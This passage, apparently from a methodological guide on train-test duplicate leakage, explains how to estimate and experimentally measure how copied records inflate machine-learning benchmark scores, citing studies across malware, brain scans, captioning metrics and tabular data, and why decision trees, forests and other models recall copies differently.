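| Variable names (JsNice), accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% | 29.4% |

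Identifiers are hard to predict in new code and easy to recall from a copy. Duplicates roughly doubled the small network's accuracy on them.

Allamanis argues that only the first two columns allow a valid comparison, because their models had the same training data. Comparing with the third column mixes the effect of recall with the effect of learning from different data. For the small network and PHOG, the two comparisons give almost the same inflation. For JsNice, retraining gives an inflation of 25.6 points instead of 20.6, and Allamanis suggests that the smaller training set hurt the model. For code2vec it gives 4.9 instead of 6.3, perhaps because the model no longer spent capacity on repeated files. A user can use the fixed-model figure to estimate how the existing model will do on new code, and a researcher can use the retrained figure to estimate what the benchmark would have reported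 without duplicates.

Deduplicating a whole dataset can also change what the test measures. In *A cautionary tale about properly vetting datasets used in supervised learning*, Huckvale and Moseley (2024) examined a table of 6,648 chemical compounds that several teams had used to predict which of 11 groups of metabolic pathways a compound belongs to. They deleted exact duplicates, which left 4,929 compounds, and then retrained a published neural network with the same code. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94.3% to 82.2%, and its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.6%.

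The duplicated compounds belonged to 2.76 pathway groups on average, compared with 1.08 for the others. Deduplicating therefore reduced every group's share of the compounds, and carbohydrate metabolism fell from 16.9% to 7.5%. F1 tends to fall when positive cases become rarer, so some of the 12-point drop probably comes from the changed mix of labels.

The accuracy figures lead to the same conclusion. With ten folds, 36% to 38% of the test records had a training copy. If the duplicated compounds were as hard as the others, remembering those copies could have corrected at most 38% of the 3.4% clean error, or 1.3 points, but accuracy fell by 1.6 points after retraining. Either the duplicated compounds were harder than average, or the retrained network was worse for some other reason.

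Larson and Leach checked whether smaller training sets explained the drops on their malware images. They kept the deduplicated test set fixed, removed every copy of its images from the training pool, and trained on either one image per duplicate group or random images with their duplicates. The models trained with duplicates were not significantly more accurate at any training-set size. Even when they trained on the whole remaining pool, which had up to 2.3 times as many images, accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the deduplicated result. They concluded that the drop came from test images that had copies in the training set. But deduplication also changed the test set, and in one MaleVis split the largest class grew from 12.9% to 29.4% of the test images.

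A difference-in-differences comparison can separate the effect of recall from the effect of losing training data, without changing the test set. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that learn from human ratings to score how well a caption fits a picture. They evaluated each model by Kendall's τ, multiplied by 100, which compares the model's ordering of captions with people's. The training set of one model, Pearl, contained 68.4% of the Polaris test set, nearly always with the same ratings. They trained Pearl on the original training set and again after removing every sample that occurred in any evaluation set, and its score on Polaris fell from 61.3 to 57.6.

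They then compared the two versions of Pearl on different groups of test samples. The original version was ahead by 6.4 points on the duplicated samples and by 1.2 points on samples whose pictures were not in the training set. Having less training data should lower scores on both groups, but losing the chance to recall answers should lower them only on the duplicated samples. The 5.2-point difference is therefore the estimated effect of the copies on those samples. As a control, they removed the same number of similar samples that had no copy in any test set, and Pearl kept its full advantage on the duplicated samples. For another model, DENEB, the estimated effect was only 0.3 points and was not significantly different from zero.

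Cross-fitting estimates the inflation without deleting data. Zhang and colleagues divided the pictures in a training set into five folds and trained five models, each without one fold. For every sample, four models had trained on the picture and one had not, so the difference between their scores measured the effect of training on it. The same duplicates raised the score of a simple linear model by 2.1 points and that of a three-layer network by 8.4, so an inflation estimate from one model can't be used to correct the score of another.

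### An estimate that its authors withdrew

In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated quantum circuits improve networks that classify brain scans. They used a public collection of 7,200 images with a fixed test set of 1,600. In the first version of the paper, they compared accuracy on test images that had a copy in the training data with accuracy on those that didn't, and estimated that leakage had added less than 0.5 points. In the revision, they withdrew this estimate as wrong.

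One problem was that the first audit missed mirrored and rotated copies. It classified 832 test images as clean, but the revised audit found training copies of 503 of them, and another 242 showed a patient who also appeared in the training set. Most of the "unseen" images were therefore not independent of the training data, which made the gap look small.

The other problem was the source of the remaining images. Of the 87 clean images, 74 were tumour scans from a source that contributed no training images for that type of tumour. Fine-tuned networks classified only 30% to 37% of the 87 correctly, against 98% or more of the images with a training copy. If Duong and colleagues had simply dropped every linked image and rescored, they would have estimated an inflation of about 60 points.

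They instead trained the same models on two sets of five folds. The looser folds kept together only the copies that the first audit had found. The stricter folds also kept together the mirrored and rotated copies and all images known to show the same patient. Accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower with the stricter folds. The fine-tuned networks lost 3.7 to 4.0 points on images that had a training copy in the looser folds, and 3.5 to 4.6 points on images that shared only a patient with the training data. On the 750 images with neither a copy nor a shared patient, the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.7, with no statistically significant changes, as expected if the copies and shared patients caused the inflation.

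The 3 to 8 points include the effect of shared patients, so they overstate the effect of copies alone. But they leave out the effect of copies that the looser folds already kept together, so the original split may have inflated scores by more than the measured difference.

A near-zero result from dropping the seen records is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is sound. Vangala and colleagues, whose own estimate was close to zero, warn that people routinely misread such results as stronger evidence than they are.

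### Confidence intervals

An inflation estimate can vary with the test records, the training run and the dataset. An interval around the estimate covers only the sources of variation that the auditor resamples.

If the records are independent, an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is enough for the accuracy on seen or unseen records. The interval matters most when few records have copies. For example, MiniRocket correctly classified all 10 seen series in the Worms dataset, but a classifier with a true accuracy of 69% would do that about one time in 40, so the 95% interval runs from 69% to 100%.

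Copies of one record are not independent, so the auditor should resample whole duplicate groups:

1. Draw duplicate groups from the test set at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. A record without copies counts as a group of one.
2. Recalculate the measured score, the clean score and their difference.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of the differences.

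Duong and colleagues did this with groups that also kept images of the same patient together. Both scores should come from the same draw, because an easy draw raises both, and most of that effect cancels out in the difference.

When the auditor replaces records, only the replaced ones can change the score. In the ciFAIR example, the 51 extra errors came from 325 new images. If errors on those images are treated as independent, the margin is about 13 errors, so ResNet-110's error rate rose by 0.51 percentage points, plus or minus 0.13. This interval accounts for random variation in which new images were chosen, but not for the possibility that they are systematically harder.

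Resampling test records doesn't capture the variation between training runs, so an estimate based on retraining also needs several runs. Larson and Leach combine the half-widths of the two intervals as √(h₁² + h₂²). For MalNet-Tiny, half-widths of 0.42 and 1.89 points give a drop of 8.4 ± 1.9 points. Three runs may not be enough. On the AndroDex collection, they estimated a drop of 2.9 ± 4.8 points from three runs and 3.7 ± 1.0 from ten. Repeated runs on the same folds also miss the variation between splits, as Huckvale and Moseley note about their own standard deviations.

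A general claim about a kind of data requires testing several datasets and resampling by dataset. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured inflation on eight tabular datasets, with three models and five splits for each. The researchers averaged the 15 results within each dataset and then resampled the eight averages. Duplicates added 1.52 points of AUC, with an interval of 0.40 to 2.80.

*bioLeak* (2026), which presents a leakage-checking package for R, reports that several kinds of leakage together inflated AUC by 0.180, with an interval of 0.174 to 0.187. The interval is narrow because it comes from 20 paired repeats of one case study, so it doesn't show how much the inflation would vary on other data.

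### Which estimate to use

| What the auditor has | Estimate | Main assumption | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published error rate e and a contamination rate c | e × c / (1 − c), as an upper limit | Seen records would be as hard as the rest | Recalculate for several matching thresholds |
| Predictions for each record, scored by accuracy | c × the seen–unseen gap, reweighted by class | The search found nearly all copies, and difficulty is similar within each class | Resample duplicate groups |
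| Predictions for each record, scored by AUC | Drop the seen records and rescore | As above, and enough unseen records remain | Resample duplicate groups and recalculate both scores |
| Few unseen records, but more data from the same source | Replace the seen records | New records are as hard as the old ones without copies | Resample the replaced records |
| Enough compute to retrain, and freedom to change the split | Regroup the folds and retrain | The groups contain all copies | Repeat over several splits and training runs, and pair the results |
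| Enough compute to retrain, but a test set that must stay fixed | Remove the copies from training, then compare the drop on seen and unseen records | Losing training data hurts both groups equally | Several training runs, resampling duplicate groups |
| Several datasets | Retrain on each one | The datasets represent the kind of data in question | Average within each dataset, then resample datasets |

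## Designing an injection experiment

In an injection experiment, the researcher starts with data that has no duplicates shared between training and evaluation, adds a known number of them, and compares the score with that of an otherwise identical run without them. Because the researcher chooses at random which evaluation records also appear in training, those records are on average as hard as the rest, which removes the main objection to comparing seen and unseen records. However, the injected duplicates may not resemble those in real data.

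### The procedure

1. Keep one record from each duplicate group, so that the clean run contains no inflation of its own.
2. Divide the records into folds, and save the fold assignments and the random seeds.
3. For each fold, train on the other folds, score the test fold, and save the prediction for every record.
4. Pick a fixed share of the test records at random and add copies of them, with their labels, to the training data.
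5. Retrain with the same settings and seeds, and score the same test records again.
6. Subtract the clean score from the contaminated one, and average over folds and seeds to get one difference per dataset.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every dose and every control.

The experiment in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* uses nearly this design, but with five random 75/25 splits instead of folds, and it copies 20% of the test rows. Clean AUC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across its eight datasets, and the copies changed AUC by less than 0.05 on each. Comparing contaminated scores on some datasets with clean scores on others could easily have missed such an effect. Pairing removes the differences between datasets by comparing each dataset only with itself.

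Fixing the seed still leaves some random variation between the runs with and without duplicates. A random forest, for example, picks its training rows by position, so adding rows changes the picks, and the two runs build different forests from the same seed. Repeating the experiment over several seeds and splits reduces the effect of this variation. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted people's traits from brain scans, with and without repeated people in the data. For one trait and samples of 400 people, the repeats raised the correlation between predicted and true values by 0.17 to 0.43 in single rounds of cross-validation. Taking the median of ten rounds narrowed the range to 0.21 to 0.33.

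Model settings should also stay fixed. If the researcher tunes them on the contaminated training data, the copies can influence the choice of settings, and the experiment then measures two effects at once.

### Where to put the copies

Copying test records into the training data makes the dose equal to the contamination rate c and leaves the test set unchanged. Rosenblatt and colleagues instead duplicated part of the dataset before splitting it. This reproduces an accident that happens in practice, but the dose no longer equals c. With 1,000 people, their 20% dose adds 200 repeats, giving 1,200 records, 400 of them in pairs. In five-fold cross-validation, about 80% of those 400 have their copy in the training data, so c is about 27%. Repeated people also count twice in the score.

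In their clean runs, Rosenblatt and colleagues kept members of a family in the same fold. Duplicating first also forced them to drop this rule in the contaminated runs, because the rule would have kept copies of a record in the same fold too. They tested this change separately and found that it raised the correlation by at most 0.02, so it explains little of the effect.

A third design divides pairs of real near-duplicates between the training and evaluation data. In *Detecting and mitigating doppelgänger bias in microbiome data*, Zhou, Ng and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of people with almost the same mix of gut bacteria. Two people counted as a pair if both were ill or both were healthy, and if their samples correlated more strongly than any sick person's did with any healthy person's. The baseline had all the pairs in the training set. The researchers then moved one member of a pair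 at a time into the validation set and retrained a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a sample by a vote of the five most similar training samples. As they divided more pairs between the two sets, accuracy rose from about 30% to 50% for colorectal cancer, from 40% to 70% for *Clostridioides difficile* infection and from 85% to 95% for inflammatory bowel disease.

The strength of this design is that the near-duplicates are real, but the rise probably overstates recall. Each step changed the validation set as well as the training set, and the paired people may have been easier to classify. In the infection data, their gut bacteria were less diverse than other people's. Two of the baselines were below the 50% that Zhou and colleagues used as the score for guessing, so small or unusual validation sets may have contributed. The selection rule also favours the classifier, because each member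 of a pair resembles its twin more than it resembles anyone with the opposite diagnosis. Scoring the same validation samples throughout, and changing only whether their twins are in the training set, would prevent changes in the validation set from affecting the score.

### Appending or replacing

Suppose a fold has 800 training records and 200 test records, and the researcher copies 40 test records into the training data. If the researcher appends the copies, the contaminated model trains on 840 distinct records instead of 800, so it may do slightly better on the other 160 test records too. If the copies replace 40 random training records, the training set is still a random sample of 800, and the score on the 160 unseen records should stay about the same.

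Appending the duplicates to the training data is simpler than replacing existing rows with them, and it is closer to how accidental duplication happens. With thousands of rows, the extra data hardly matters. For small datasets, replacing is safer because it keeps the training set the same size. In both cases the researcher should report the change in performance separately for seen and unseen records, because any gain on unseen records comes from something other than recall.

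### Exact or altered copies

Exact copies usually show the largest effect because they are the easiest for a model to recall, but altered copies are more realistic. Huang, Ploenzke and Braun (2021), in *SNIP*, studied family histories of cancer, where the same family can appear several times with different details. They simulated 10,000 families, added duplicates, and put a random number of errors into each duplicate, 1.5 on average. Each error either flipped a yes/no entry or added up to nine to a number. Under this rule, about 22% of the duplicates remain exact copies.

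The alterations should resemble the differences that occur naturally in the data. If an audit has already found natural near-duplicates, the researcher can alter the fields that differ within those pairs, at the same rate.

Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, used only exact copies, because near-copies would also have introduced inconsistent spelling of the same value, a problem they were studying separately. To measure how much recall depends on exactness, a researcher can test exact copies and near-copies in separate runs at the same dose.

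### Choosing doses and datasets

If recall is the only effect, and the model recalls each copied record equally well at every dose, accuracy should rise in proportion to c. Three doses are enough to check this, and one should be close to the contamination rate that an audit found.

The number of copies of each record is a second quantity to vary. In the duplicate generator that Budach and colleagues built, the user sets how much larger the dataset should become, up to five times in their experiments. The generator adds duplicates class by class to keep the class balance the same. It can give every chosen record one copy, or draw the number of copies from a uniform, normal or Zipf distribution. A Zipf distribution gives a few records very many copies and most records few. Researchers who insert test examples into a language model's training text also have to choose how often to repeat them.

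Training time can also serve as a dose. Zhang and colleagues saved the caption-scoring model Pearl after every pass over its training data. On test samples that also occurred in training, the versions trained with the duplicates gained about two points per pass while the versions trained without them stayed level, so the gap grew from 2.5 to 10.4 points. On all other samples, the two sets of versions scored within half a point of each other. Pearl's training procedure picks a stopping point by validation score, which barely changed between passes, so the amount of inflation in a run was close to arbitrary. The clean and contaminated runs should therefore train for the same number of passes, fixed in advance.

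The choice of datasets affects the result as much as the dose. The table gives the average AUC of three models on the datasets in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* when the training data includes copies of 20% of the test rows. The last column is the increase in AUC divided by the gap between the clean AUC and a perfect score of 1.

| Dataset | Clean AUC | Increase (points) | Share of the possible increase |
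|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 150 columns | 0.735 | 4.82 | 18% |
| Extramarital affairs survey | 0.703 | 3.57 | 12% |
| Synthetic, 250 rows | 0.849 | 2.57 | 17% |
| 1996 US election survey | 0.957 | 0.76 | 18% |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.983 | 0.14 | 8% |
| Wine | 0.997 | 0.04 | 13% |
| Iris flowers | 0.991 | −0.02 | −2% |

The increases in points differ by a factor of more than 100, but seven of the eight datasets gained between 8% and 18% of the possible increase. An average in points therefore depends heavily on how many easy datasets the researcher included, and reporting the share as well makes results easier to compare. The shares for wine and iris are very rough because their clean scores leave almost no room for an increase.

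### Copying training records as a control

Adding copies changes the size of the training set and gives some records extra weight, and either can change the score even if the model recalls no test records. To measure these effects, the researcher runs a third version that adds the same number of copies of training records instead. If the score rises with test copies but doesn't change with training copies, recall is the likely cause. This control doesn't account for the extra information in appended test records, so it works best when the copies replace other rows. If the copies are appended, the researcher can add fresh records that are in neither set, if any are available.

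Budach and colleagues in effect ran only this control. They split each dataset 80/20 first and then duplicated records within the training set, within the test set, or within both, so the copies they added never crossed the split. The performance of five kinds of classifier on three tables changed little, even when 80% of the rows were surplus copies. The largest changes were drops for a decision tree and a small neural network on a table of 1,000 loans, where copies gave too much weight to single records. Because the experiment did not test cross-split duplicates, it is not evidence that duplicates are harmless in general.

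The family-history experiment shows how a missing control can mislead. Huang and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict whether a person carries a harmful BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation. They compared three setups and repeated each 100 times:

- In the first, they split the duplicated data at random, trained on one half and tested on the other. AUC rose as they added duplicates.
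- In the second, they trained on the duplicated data and tested on separate clean data. The number of carriers that the model predicted moved further from the actual number.
- In the third, they trained on the clean data and tested on the duplicated data. AUC rose again.

In the third setup no test family has a copy in the training data, so recall can't explain the rise. The mix of families is a likelier explanation, because Huang and colleagues varied how many of the duplicates came from families with a lot of cancer, and such families are probably easier to rank. The same change could account for much of the rise in the first setup, where the model had only five inputs and thousands of training families, so it could hardly memorize any one of them. The errors in the model's predicted probabilities also grew in both setups, whereas recall should have shrunk them.

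### The random-label check

If the labels are random, no model can do better than chance on new records, so any reliable accuracy above chance comes from leakage. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) randomly labelled 200 people "Alzheimer's" or "healthy" and trained three neural networks on slices of their brain scans. Accuracy was 49% to 53% when they kept all of a person's slices in either training or evaluation, and 94% to 96% when they split the slices at random. The networks were recognizing people rather than exact copies, but the check works the same way for both.

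A smaller version takes only a few lines of code. In *A Cautionary Tale about SMOTE*, a post on the blog Data Science Confidential, Richard generated 100 rows of random numbers with random labels, duplicated every row, and split the 200 rows in half. A random forest scored 80%. About half of the test rows have a duplicate in the training half, so a model that recalls those and guesses the rest should score about 75%. A single run with 100 test rows can easily differ from that by five points.

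With balanced random labels, the expected accuracy is

50% + c × (accuracy on seen records − 50%)

so the check also measures how well a model recalls single records. If c is 10% and the model scores 54%, it gets 90% of the seen records right.

The researcher has to assign the labels before making the copies. Shuffling labels row by row afterwards gives many copies a different label from their original, so recalling the copy no longer helps and the check finds nothing even when the leak is large. In existing data, every record in a duplicate group needs the same random label, just as Yagis and colleagues gave each person one random label for all their slices. The test set must also be large enough to distinguish the effect of the leak from chance, which typically moves accuracy by about 1.6 points with 1,000 independent records.

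Inflation is larger on random labels than on most real tasks, because a clean error of 50% leaves more room for improvement. It is also large for real targets that are almost unpredictable. In one dataset, Rosenblatt and colleagues could not predict attention problems from clean data (correlation 0.01), but a 20% dose of repeated people raised the correlation by 0.28. For age, which they predicted well from clean data (0.80), the correlation rose by only 0.04. Their model was linear, but it used about 1,800 brain connections to describe at most 605 people, so it could still fit individuals.

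### Roth's experiment on 2,047 datasets

Roth ran by far the largest of these injection experiments on tables. The datasets come mostly from the public repository OpenML, and all are for yes/no classification. They have between 100 and 946,799 rows, with a median of 1,901 rows and 18 columns. Roth started with 2,288 distinct datasets and dropped 241 that failed to load or missed requirements such as a minimum number of rows.

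For each dataset and algorithm, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation twice with the same folds and seed, once clean and once with duplicates, and recorded the difference in AUC (ΔAUC). The doses were 5%, 10% and 30%. Logistic regression and random forests ran on all 2,047 datasets, decision trees and nearest neighbours on 2,005, and naive Bayes and XGBoost on 989. The effect grew with the dose for all six algorithms, but its size varied widely.

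Roth summarises each result with d_z, the mean difference across datasets divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose duplicates raise one model's AUC by 1, 2, 3 and 2 points on four datasets, and another's by 0, 8, −2 and 2 points. Both models gain 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 0.8 for the first and 4.3 for the second, so d_z is 2.4 and 0.46 respectively. A high d_z means the effect is consistent across datasets, though it may still be small. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d_z of 1 means about 84% of the datasets show an increase.

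A higher d_z doesn't necessarily mean a larger increase in AUC. In a web summary of the study, *Which leakage types actually matter?* (2026), Roth reports that picking the best of ten model configurations by test score raised AUC by 0.040, with a d_z of 0.93. Duplicating 10% of the data raised a decision tree's AUC by only 0.024, but with a d_z of 1.11. d_z also depends on which datasets are in the sample, so it is risky to compare d_z between algorithms that ran on different subsets. Noisy measurements lower d_z because they widen the spread of the differences.

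### The noise floor and the two halves

Roth measured how much scores vary by chance by comparing clean runs that differed only in their random seed. Logistic regression gave identical scores every time. For random forests, the scores on a typical dataset had a standard deviation of 0.0027 AUC across seeds, and in 10.4% of cases a new seed changed which algorithm looked better. Roth therefore treats any ΔAUC below 0.003, or any d_z below 0.06, as possibly due to the seed.

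This limit is cautious for an average over 2,047 datasets, because random differences mostly cancel out, but it is probably too lenient for a single dataset. Logistic regression would have scored differently on different folds, so the comparison seems to leave out that source of variation.

Roth also used a hash to assign each dataset to a discovery half or a confirmation half, with about 1,020 in each, in order to form hypotheses on the first half and test them on the second. The headline duplication effect had a d_z of 0.90 in the discovery half and 0.89 in the confirmation half. This agreement makes it very unlikely that the result depends on a few odd datasets. It doesn't rule out a programming error or an unrepresentative collection, because both halves share the same code and sources.

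### What the percentage refers to

Roth never defines what "10% duplication" is a percentage of. The introduction describes training on copies of evaluation rows, and a separate experiment that combines several kinds of leakage mentions 10% "test-row duplication". The duplication experiment itself has only a duplication rate. For a dataset of 1,000 rows and five folds, the possible meanings give very different contamination rates:

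| Meaning of 10% | Copies | Contamination rate c |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the test rows, copied into training | 20 per fold | 10% |
| 10% of all rows, duplicated before the split | 100 in total | 14.5% |
| Copies of test rows equal to 10% of the training rows | 80 per fold | 40% |

The third meaning is unlikely. At the 30% dose it would require 240 copies of 200 test rows, so most or all of the test set would be in training. A decision tree would then score close to 1, but the highest average rise that Roth gives for this class of leakage is 0.073. The first meaning fits the wording best, but the second is also consistent with the results. Converting Roth's figures into inflation per point of c is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 1.5.

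### Oversampling

Roth also tested oversampling on 777 datasets with unbalanced classes. Random copying gave a d_z of 0.56, and SMOTE, which blends neighbouring records, gave 0.55. The two sets of differences had nearly the same mean, spread and shape, so blending offers no protection. A synthetic record lies between two real ones, and if one of those is in the test set, a flexible model will tend to give it the label of its synthetic neighbour. Richard describes a colleague's random forest that seemed to be 97% accurate after SMOTE but was about 50% accurate on held-out data.

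In another experiment, Roth cut 206 datasets down to different sizes, kept the class balance the same, and measured the inflation from oversampling at each size:

| Rows | Mean ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.247 |
| 100 | 0.212 |
| 200 | 0.177 |
| 500 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.079 |
| 2,000 | 0.069 |

Inflation was 3.6 times as high at 50 rows as at 2,000. Roth's explanation is that a model with little data relies heavily on the copied rows, while a model with more data already predicts well without them. Roth did not extend the test to larger sizes because only 59 of the larger datasets were unbalanced enough.

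Roth describes oversampling in two contradictory ways. In the introduction, Roth classes it as copies of training records that stay on one side of the split. In the results section, Roth describes oversampling before splitting, which puts copies on both sides, and the web summary also has "SMOTE before split". The reported results fit the second description much better. Copies confined to the training data would leave the test fair, and it is hard to see how they could raise AUC by 0.247.

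### Does inflation depend on dataset size?

Roth concludes from a regression that dataset size hardly matters within any one kind of leakage. This conflicts with the table above, mostly because the regression gives each of seven experiments its own average effect but fits a single slope for size to all of them. The experiments include oversampling, 10% duplication and scaling columns before the split, which has almost no effect at any size. A steep decline in one experiment and flat lines in others therefore produce a shallow slope overall.

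Roth also treats any effect between −0.02 and 0.02 AUC as zero. The estimated slope was −0.002 per standard deviation of log size, with an interval from −0.003 to −0.002. The regression therefore showed a small decline with size, which Roth classifies as null. By the same rule, the 0.004 that duplicates added to naive Bayes would also count as null.

Roth offers a different explanation, Simpson's paradox, in which combining unlike groups creates a trend that none of them has alone. That doesn't fit, because Roth also reports the correlation with log size separately for each experiment, and it was −0.37 for oversampling. The experiment that cut datasets down is more direct evidence, since it compares the same datasets at different sizes. In the brain-scan experiment, the effect was also larger with fewer people. Splitting by slice raised the accuracy of the three networks by 28 to 31 points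 with 200 people, and by 41 to 45 points with random subsets of 34 of those people. Roth made no such comparison for plain duplicates, so how their effect changes with size is still uncertain.

### Limits of the evidence

Roth uses synthetic duplicates and doesn't test whether natural ones have the same effect. Natural duplicates are rarely a random sample, and if they are easier than other records, the real inflation would be smaller. The clean runs may also contain duplicates, because Roth removed repeated datasets from the collection but doesn't describe removing repeated rows within a dataset. Any that remain would make the injected duplicates look less harmful.

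The experiments cover only yes/no classification with six algorithms, so the results don't directly apply to tasks with many classes, numerical predictions or neural networks. One person chose the datasets, wrote the code, recorded the predictions and judged whether they came true. Roth also develops a software package that blocks several kinds of leakage, although the paper reports that removing the few datasets from that package changes no finding.

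The raw result files are not yet public, and the program to rerun every experiment with one command is still in development. By contrast, *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* includes its scripts and the results of every run, so readers can recompute its averages, though these cover only eight datasets. Publishing the code for Roth's duplication experiment would clarify what the percentages mean.

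## Why a decision tree gains more than a random forest

In Roth's injection experiments, duplicates raised the AUC of a decision tree more consistently than that of a random forest, and barely raised that of naive Bayes. When the duplicates are exact copies, both the tree and the forest give nearly every copied record its training label. The tree gains more because it makes more mistakes on new records, so it has more room to improve on copied ones. Roth attributes the difference to the forest memorizing less than a single tree because it combines many trees, but for exact copies this explanation is mostly wrong.

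### A copied row in a single tree

A decision tree sorts records with a series of yes/no questions, such as whether a customer's monthly bill is above $50. Training chooses each question to separate the classes as well as possible. A fully grown tree keeps splitting the records until every final group, called a leaf, holds training records of only one class. A new record gets the label of the leaf it falls into.

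If a test record has an exact copy in the training data, both take the same branch at every split in a decision tree and end in the same leaf. The leaf has the copy's label, so the tree classifies the test record correctly, however unusual the record is. The only exception is when another training row has identical features and a different label.

Limiting the tree's growth weakens this effect. If every leaf must hold at least 20 training rows, the copy has at most one vote in 20 and usually doesn't change the prediction.

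### A copied row in a random forest

Bagging trains each tree in a forest on its own bootstrap sample of n rows, drawn with replacement from the n training rows. One draw misses a given row with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 36.8%. The row is therefore in about 63.2% of the samples.

Every fully grown tree that trained on the row votes for its label. Even if all the other trees vote for the wrong class, the right label gets 63.2% of the votes on average. Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, give the probability that at least half of B trees trained on a row, using the binomial distribution. Requiring a strict majority gives these figures:

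| Trees in the forest | Chance that most of them trained on a given row |
|---|---|
| 25 | 91.3% |
| 50 | 96.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% |
| 500 | practically 100% |

These are worst cases, because some of the trees that did not train on the record usually vote correctly too. If 30% of them do, the right label gets 74% of the votes on average, and even a forest of 25 trees is right more than 99% of the time. A second copy of the record in the training data also raises the share of correct votes, because about 86% of the trees then train on at least one copy.

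Mentch and Zhou use the formula to argue against *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015), which attributes the accuracy of forests partly to their fitting every training label. With 1,000 rows and 100 trees, the worst-case chance that a forest gets all 1,000 labels right is about 1%. But inflation depends on the share of copied records that the forest gets right, and a forest that misses five training labels in 1,000 still gets 99.5% of them right.

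Regression forests reproduce copied rows less exactly than classification forests do, because they average the trees' predictions instead of taking a vote. With bootstrap sampling, about 63% of the trees train on a copied row and, if fully grown, predict its value exactly. The forest's error on that row is therefore about 37% of what it would have been without the copy, and its squared error about 14%. *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?* (2022) points out that without bootstrap sampling every tree trains on every row, so a forest of fully grown trees fits the training data exactly.

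Altered copies are harder to recall than exact ones because a tree misses an altered copy if one of its splits separates the two versions. If this happens in more than about a fifth of the trees that trained on the record, the rest of those trees no longer guarantee a majority, and the forest's prediction depends on how the other trees vote.

### Nearest neighbours, boosted trees, logistic regression and naive Bayes

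A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote of the k most similar training rows, and an exact copy is always the nearest. With k = 1, the copy decides the label alone, so every duplicated record gets the label of its training copy. With k = 5, the copy has one vote in five and replaces the row that would have been fifth-nearest, so it changes the result only if the vote would otherwise have been lost by three to two. If each neighbour independently has the right label 70% of the time, accuracy is 84% on records without a copy in the training data and 92% on records with one, so the copies correct only half of the errors. Some versions weight neighbours by closeness, so an identical row outweighs all the others.

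XGBoost, a popular boosting program, builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the ones before. By default, each tree is at most six splits deep, so it has at most 64 leaves. Roth's median dataset has 1,901 rows, and each round of five-fold cross-validation trains on about 1,520 of them, so a tree with all 64 leaves averages about 24 rows per leaf. Because a copied row shares its leaf with others and a penalty shrinks each correction, the model only partly memorizes the row's label. It memorizes more as trees are added, because later trees concentrate on the rows that the model still gets wrong. With enough trees, boosting can fit every training label.

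**Logistic regression** has one weight per column, and a single row among thousands barely moves the weights. It can memorize rows only when there are many columns relative to the number of rows. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) tested this limit with simulated radio recordings that had 20 features. The leak in that test came from shared recordings, not copied rows. The theory predicted that a linear classifier could memorize up to about eight recordings with certainty, and that this ability would collapse once the number of recordings exceeded half the number of features. A random forest's inflated accuracy stayed high well past that point.

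Gaussian naive Bayes stores only the mean and variance of each column for each class. In a class of 500 rows, adding one row moves each mean 1/501 of the way toward that row's value. Naive Bayes also treats the columns as independent within a class, so it can't learn that a particular combination of values belongs to one record.

Mentch and Zhou use the degrees of freedom, which measure how closely a model that predicts numbers follows single training rows. The degrees of freedom are the sum over training rows of the covariance between a row's label and the model's prediction for it, divided by the variance σ² of the noise in the labels. They equal the number of columns for ordinary linear regression and the number of rows for a model that reproduces every label.

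Averaged over the n training rows, a model's expected squared error is lower on a copied row than on a new measurement with the same features by 2σ² × degrees of freedom / n, where σ² is the noise variance. With 20 columns and 2,000 rows, the difference is 0.02σ² for linear regression and 2σ² for a nearest-neighbour model with k = 1. In Mentch and Zhou's simulations, forests had more degrees of freedom when their trees were larger and when each split could choose among more columns. Limiting each split to a random subset of columns therefore reduces memorization in regression, separately from the effect of bootstrap sampling.

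### Recall and clean error

The gap between accuracy on seen and unseen records is the clean error times the share of those errors that a copy corrects, so:

inflation = c × share of errors corrected × clean error

The table applies this with a contamination rate c of 10%.

| Model | Accuracy on unseen records | Accuracy on seen records | Share of errors corrected | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
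| Fully grown tree | 80% | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Random forest | 88% | 100% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 5 | 84% | 92% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 82% | 5% | 0.1 |

The accuracies in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. A tree can gain more than a forest when both recall every copy, because the tree has more errors to correct. Here the tree makes 20 errors per 100 unseen records and the forest makes 12. Logistic regression makes nearly as many errors as the tree but gains almost nothing, because it doesn't recall the copies.

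### Why AUC behaves differently

A fully grown tree gives every record a score of 0 or 1 because each leaf assigns 100% probability to one class (Mueller, 2017, *Random forest prediction probability value is limited to a single decimal point*, a message to the scikit-learn mailing list). With only two scores, the tree's AUC equals the average of its accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. The simple formula, inflation = c × (1 − clean AUC), therefore holds exactly for a tree with perfect recall. For example, a clean AUC of 0.80 rises to 0.82 when c is 10%.

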